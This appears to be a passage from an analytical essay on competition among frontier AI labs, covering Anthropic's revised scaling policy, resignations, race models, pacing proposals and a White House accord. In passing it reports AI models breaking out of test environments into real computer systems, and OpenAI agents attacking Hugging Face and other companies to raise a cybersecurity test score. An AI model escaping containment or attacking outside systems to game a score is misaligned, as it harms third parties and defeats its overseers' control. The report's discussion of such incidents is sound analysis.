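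The policy also contains an argument that could have come from a race model. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy is the clearest evidence that competition has changed a frontier lab's safety commitments, because Anthropic gives competition as a reason. However, Anthropic wrote that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it was acting on what it expected to happen.

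Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned many promises, including the one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. If so, the old promise was less firm than it looked, and rivals had less reason to rely on it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

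Some of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, and they depend on its rivals. They apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
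| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| The race is close, and it lacks that evidence about at least one rival | No specific delay, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

The first row works like Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The second is the careful outcome of a coordination game. The third is the situation of most concern in race models. Here Anthropic may continue, but it must explain its reasons in a public report. If those reasons rest largely on the risks that other companies' models create anyway, its board and an oversight trust must approve.

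The second promise also depends on Anthropic knowing what rivals do in private. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A lab that wanted Anthropic to wait would therefore have to show its safety work to outsiders, so the rule somewhat encourages openness.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In July, it clarified that a model would not count as doubling the pace of progress if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The promises in the table therefore take effect later than they would if Anthropic compared the pace with what it would have been without AI.

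### What departing employees said

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate under such pressure, not that it was fake. Coxon also complained that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

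Neither company immediately responded to reporters, though Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

David Robinson's criticism bears more directly on testing. He quit OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay for The Atlantic, he complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the problem was the company's culture. OpenAI responded that it keeps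 strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson also objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable.

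People who resign in protest are an unrepresentative sample, because satisfied employees rarely write publicly about why they stay. They also leave for different reasons. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) found that they shared ethical concerns but that their exact reasons varied. Still, Robinson could see how launches affected safety reports, and his account agrees with what testers had told the Financial Times 18 months earlier.

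### Evidence that safety work has grown

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several also released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If competition simply pushed safety down to the minimum, these companies would have had little reason to add safeguards after inconclusive tests.

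Anthropic credits its own policy with some of this. To meet the policy's requirements, the company built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies have since added similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable policies within months of Anthropic's first version. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's precautions.

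The rewritten policy also added requirements that Anthropic publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Before the rewrite, Anthropic had already begun publishing separate reports on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, as it found it increasingly hard to rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

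More safety documents do not necessarily mean more voluntary effort, because frontier developers now have legal duties to explain how they manage severe risks. OpenAI, for example, has published a separate framework to show how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union. The amount of testing can also be a misleading measure of safety effort. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring, so greater caution temporarily reduced the amount of testing.

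### Does the record fit the models?

OpenAI had few close rivals when it tested GPT-4, but several by 2025. Armstrong and colleagues would predict shorter tests in the later period. The race still looked close in late 2026, when Stanciuc counted Anthropic among the three most capable AI companies and Fortune described it as competing intensely with OpenAI. These descriptions are rough, and unreleased models could make the real gap wider or narrower.

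The Future of Life Institute's grades fit another prediction, that laggards take less care than leaders. The three companies with the best grades were also those usually considered the frontier developers. But richer companies can afford more safety staff, and customers, courts and regulators may watch them more closely, so the grades would probably look similar even if nobody cut corners to catch up.

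There is less evidence about the prize. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in 2026, which could make being ahead on a particular date especially valuable. But a company's total value is a poor measure of the prize because it includes what the company would be worth if it lost the race. Nobody has shown that either company tested less when the prize grew.

Spillovers between companies have both helped and hurt safety. Safety policies and filters have spread, although rivals in the race models might keep useful methods to themselves. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. The two companies announced their incidents in test environments about a week apart, which may be a sign of shared faults. The first announcement might also have led the second company to look harder for such incidents.

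Coxon named foreign competitors as one source of pressure, and Fortune reported that both companies wanted to stay ahead of Chinese ones. No published evidence links a shorter test to a Chinese release. Anthropic blamed slow government action partly on a shift towards competitiveness, so foreign rivalry may have had a less direct effect, by weakening rules that could have relieved the pressure between domestic companies.

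### What else could explain it?

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests became cheaper | OpenAI automated much of its testing | Employees said tests were less thorough, not only faster |
| Some dangers turned out to be smaller | Anthropic relaxed an early threshold for models that can copy themselves | Anthropic can no longer make a strong case that the biological risks are low |
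| Leaders changed | Five people who led safety work at OpenAI had left or were leaving by mid-2026 | Anthropic also withdrew a promise |

A change in a company's rules often has more than one plausible explanation. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the longest interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of well, though the change also looks like a cut. Anthropic also admitted that one set of evaluations had been three days late, and that some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make it look less dangerous than it was.

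In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. It argued that the standard was for dangers that come mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from theft. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change the same month it first applied the standard to a model. It could have done so because it had learned something about the risk or because it was short of time.

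OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would address persuasion through rules on how people may use its products. The removal was a decision about which harms the framework should cover and does not mean that OpenAI found persuasion to be harmless.

A change of leadership may also be an effect of competition rather than a separate explanation for cuts to safety work. If a race makes cautious people quit and their successors approve shorter tests, both the race and the new leaders caused the cut. Someone who compared the company before and after the change would attribute the cut entirely to the new leaders.

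### Why a close race and thin testing could go together

Between 2023 and 2026, the race became closer, models became more capable, automated tests improved and companies released models more often. Because these changes happened together, and at only a handful of companies, a correlation between any two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other.

Causation could also run the other way, because less testing can make a race look closer. Suppose a leader releases a model in January and a rival finishes training an equally good one in February. If the rival tests for three months, it launches in May and appears to be four months behind. If it tests for a week, it launches in February and appears to be one month behind, although its technology is no better.

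To separate these possibilities, researchers would need a lab's records for each model showing how long the lab planned to test, how long it actually tested, how many people and how much computing power it used, and which tests it dropped. They would also need to know when the lab learned of a rival's launch. The most useful cases would be launches the lab did not expect, because it could not have planned its schedule around them.

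Suppose a lab always plans 30 days of testing. It completes 27 days on average when no rival launches during the tests, but only 20 when one launches unexpectedly. Better automation or a new safety chief should affect both averages in the same way, so the seven-day difference would be good evidence that competition shortens tests. The three-day shortfall when no rival launches would need another explanation.

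A rival's launch may give a lab useful information as well as put it under pressure. If the rival's model turns out to be safe, or its safety report describes a method the lab can copy, a careful lab might sensibly stop testing early. Researchers could check this by looking at which tests the lab dropped and comparing how many serious faults users later found in the two groups of models. If the models with 20 days of testing had no more faults than the others, losing the week may have done little harm, at least for faults that show up soon enough to count.

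## Why have competing AI companies proposed to slow down?

In a simple race model, a company that slows down alone only loses ground. Yet in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and in November one of those companies, Anthropic, delayed training its next model.

A company can sincerely want everybody to slow down without being willing to go first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, evenly placed teams would do better if all of them were completely safe, but none gains by being careful alone. Each would therefore vote for a rule that bound them all, while continuing to cut safety until the rule took effect.

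### From Davos to December

At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would prefer a pause if their competitors joined. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside companies, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training after the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

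In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further in September, calling for a slowdown without waiting for a new emergency. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each lab, then coordinating the pace of development among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Fudenberg and Koh list Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk among those who supported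 the call.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), labs would need adequate safeguards before each step up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two still praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

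Pachocki had already suggested a way to set such limits, as Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported. His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty about what comes next is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means a better model. Each lab would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep capability at the same level as safety.

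Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. Perplexity leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve science problems. Labs could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning, so they could keep racing while staying within the limit.

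### How much time would the delays buy?

Amodei announced Anthropic's own steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. The company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by then. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

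In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, while other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this figure is probably slightly too low, and that the 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic maintained it throughout the takeoff.

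The table combines these estimates with Gan's baseline, in which three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The two waiting periods are delays in reaching AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The last two columns assume that labs delay by doing research more slowly, and that any lab that doesn't delay keeps its old speed.

| Measure | Median delay | Risk if one lab arrives that much later | Risk if all three do |
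|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 4 weeks | 74.4% | 73% |
| 60- to 90-day wait throughout takeoff | 3.5–5 months | 72% | 66% |

The two models represent delay differently, so these sizes are only rough. They suggest that Anthropic's training delay matters more as evidence of how willing the company is to hold back than for the extra time it provides.

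### Four possible motives

The companies may fear a disaster that would harm them all, or the leader may be far enough ahead to slow down. Established companies may want rules that keep new competitors out. Or proposing a slowdown may be an easy way to sound responsible. These motives can coexist, but each would lead companies to behave differently.

| Motive | What should happen next |
|---|---|
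| Fear of a shared disaster | Rivals match each other's delays once they can check them |
| A comfortable lead | Only the leader delays, and it stops when a rival gets close |
| Protection from new rivals | Companies support rules with high fixed costs and resist limits on their own best models |
| Good publicity at little cost | Delays stay short, and companies avoid promises that would be expensive to keep |

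### Has the danger become large enough?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms become more willing to pace themselves if the hazard rises or safety advances faster. Amodei claims both have happened. The attack on Hugging Face made him more worried, and he thinks researchers can learn much more about safety from today's models than they could from those of 2023. He writes that in 2023 it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra months from a slowdown.

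Gan's model supports this reasoning. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only expose the labs to danger for longer, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

The timing fits too, since Altman began talking about pacing after his own company's agents had attacked others. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a joint slowdown once the danger grew. They would need a rule with penalties, though, whereas firms in a coordination game would need only a way to check on each other. Amodei has asked for both, proposing outside evaluators and a law that would let the government block dangerous training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, which sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma.

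A better test would be whether OpenAI or Google responds to Anthropic's delay by delaying too, before any law requires it. The clearest example so far of one company matching another is Anthropic publishing its perplexity figures after OpenAI did, and sharing data is a smaller sacrifice than waiting.

### Can the leader afford to wait?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading firm can be only as careful as its lead allows. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that the AI race was being won by Anthropic, which later delayed its training. If Anthropic is a few months ahead, it can wait six weeks and still be first.

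This doesn't explain why OpenAI and Musk's company, which were behind according to this account, also supported pacing. A company that is behind may favor a slowdown that binds the leader, because that gives it time to catch up. If that is their motive, we would expect them to support limits on the most advanced models but not to slow down themselves.

Amodei also has a reason to keep Anthropic ahead. He argues that leading lets it raise other companies' safety standards more effectively, though he accepts that this also speeds up the whole field. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a joint American slowdown could use up their lead fairly quickly. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow more time for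 negotiations.

### Would established companies gain from restraint?

Firms can profit from a slower race even if the technology is harmless. In Loury's patent race model, competition makes firms overspend on research, so each would earn more if they all slowed down together. A joint slowdown could raise AI companies' profits in the same way. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

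Rules could also keep out new competitors. An audit that costs $50 million a year, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $100 million. Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require the kinds of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic less than its rivals.

A limit on capability would at first help entrants. If nobody may build a model better than today's best, the leader has to stop while an entrant can still catch up. OpenAI's proposal is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to hold back entrants, unless established companies expect to be the first to show that their safeguards justify a higher limit. Amodei's proposed audits and evaluators would apply to frontier companies, so a small entrant would not have to pay for them until it came close to the frontier.

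Amodei has also rejected some protections that an established company might want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not shield companies from liability. If Anthropic later backed a bill without these conditions, that would be evidence that self-interest motivated its proposal to slow down.

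### What has it cost them?

Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it is much easier to endorse pacing than to defend any particular way of doing it. A company that meant to race could have signed the July statement or praised Amodei's essay, so its rivals can't learn much from either about what it will do.

Anthropic's later steps are more informative because they use up resources. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, which could cost it sales.

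Investors did not seem to think Anthropic was giving up much. Its shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose the race because of the delay, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

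Anthropic has therefore done more than talk, but the training delay is short and the 14-day wait is an experiment it can end. If Anthropic lengthens the delays once it starts losing customers because of them, that would count against the view that they are mainly for publicity.

### What did the companies promise the White House?

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Gan describes it, each company promised four layers of oversight:

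- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties, though it says that turning these steps into law may make sense later.

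Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it has no rule on speed. Each lab can still choose how much computing power to put into capability research, and it gains as much as before from being first. In Gan's model, if the audits led every lab to double the share of its computing power that goes to safety research, from 5% to 10%, the labs would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 59%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 68%. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the chance would be 5%.

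The model leaves out one way audits could affect speed. If a lab had to pass an audit before training or launching an AI model, the audit would limit how fast the lab could move. The accord doesn't give auditors the power to block training or launches, but a law based on it could.

### If only one lab slows down

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise about speed would not solve the problem, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Gan also calculated what would happen if one of the three labs kept such a promise anyway and the other two responded in their own interest.

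| Share of computing power the restrained lab puts into research | Rivals' share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% (the common rule) | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even if one lab almost stops its research, risk falls only 27% as much as it would under the common rule. A catastrophe can still start at either of the other two labs, which slow down only partly.

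The remaining labs slow down at all because they have more to lose. Once one lab has practically left the race, each of the other two has an even chance of winning instead of one in three. Its expected stake rises from 2B to 2.5B, where B is the value of a lab's business without the prize. Arriving a month earlier now adds slightly more to its chance of winning, but not enough to offset the larger stake. So a smaller reduction in danger is enough to justify a month's delay, 7.5% instead of 8.3%.

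This response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were less than three times B, a slight slowdown would lead rivals to speed up. Anthropic therefore can't count on its example to slow the others. Its six-week delay is also far smaller than the restraint in the table.

### Can audits make restraint visible?

Audits could still help rivals slow down together, since firms are more willing to do so if they can see that others have. Amodei considers placing evaluators inside the labs the key step in verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

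Karpf doubts that evaluators inside AI companies would stay independent without government backing. A company can withdraw the access it has granted them, whereas the law requires banks to accept resident supervisors. Evaluators who earn much less than the engineers beside them may also hope for a job at the company. The garages that passed polluting cars to keep their customers had a similar conflict of interest.

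In an early assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing, but a rival would have to rely on METR's judgement.

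Some figures may be safer to share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The division of computing power is closest to what Gan's common rule would limit. If every lab published that figure and outside evaluators confirmed it, rivals could check whether a slowdown was real without learning how one another's models work. The White House Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so it may give this assurance to a company's board but not to the rivals deciding whether to slow down.
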